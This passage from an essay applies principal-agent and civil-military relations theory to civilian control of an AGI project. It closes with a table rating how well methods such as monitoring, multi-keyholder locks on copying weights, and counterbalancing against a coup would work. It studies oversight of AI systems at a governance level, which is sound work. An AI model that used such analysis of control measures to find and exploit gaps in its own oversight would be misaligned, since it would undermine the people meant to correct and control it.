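Scholars have also applied principal-agent theory to intelligence agencies, which hide most of their work, and to contractors, who answer to shareholders as well as the government. They still asked who delegates to whom, but the methods of control differed, since warheads needed locks and spies needed oversight by congressional committees with clearances. An AGI project would need its own methods too, but its planners could draw on this earlier work.

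Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives another reason to expect that organizations will still matter. Even when automation replaces people, it increases the need for things that complement it. Cars replaced carriages only after people had built roads, repair shops and gasoline stations. Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to need more rules and administration, which would leave many people for civilians to supervise. This is a good argument while people do the complementary work, but it gets weaker as AI learns to do that work too.

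Feaver's agency theory covers the project's staff much better than it covers the model. Civilians can monitor a model, often more closely than a person, but the prospect of promotion or prison may not affect its behavior. They would have to correct it by retraining, which the staff would carry out.

The assumption about the civilian principal is the hardest to fix. Nuclear command never solved this problem, since the president can still order a launch alone. The framers addressed it by dividing control of the military. According to the Washington Examiner's *No, Trump is not creating a civil-military crisis*, Huntington complained that this division made civilian control difficult in practice. Some of that difficulty would be worth keeping in an AGI project.

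| Theory | How it is supposed to work | Condition it needs | Would a project meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huntington's objective control | Experts get autonomy and stay out of politics | A profession with a shared code, and technical choices that are separate from political ones | Mostly no, because training a model mixes the two |
| Janowitz's ties to society | Staff act on values they share with the public | Regular, open contact with civilian life | Not while the work is secret, though fixed terms would help |
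| Schiff's concordance | Staff, leaders and citizens agree on the arrangements | Citizens know what the arrangements are | Partly, if Congress publishes the rules |
| Feaver's agency theory | Monitoring and punishment make obedience pay | Capable inspectors, replaceable staff and a leader who respects the constitution | Partly, if Congress pays for inspectors and the staff are replaceable |
| Assertive nuclear control | Locks and several keyholders prevent unauthorized use | Rare decisions and independent keyholders | Yes for copying weights, no for everyday requests |
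| High reliability theory | Good management prevents most accidents | Time to learn how each system behaves | Only if the project accepts slower progress |
| Counterbalancing | A rival force resists a coup | A rival of similar strength with a separately trained model | Only if a close second developer exists |
| Subjective control | One party or group binds the force to itself | Loyal monitors who understand the work | Possibly, but it would protect the party and not the constitution |
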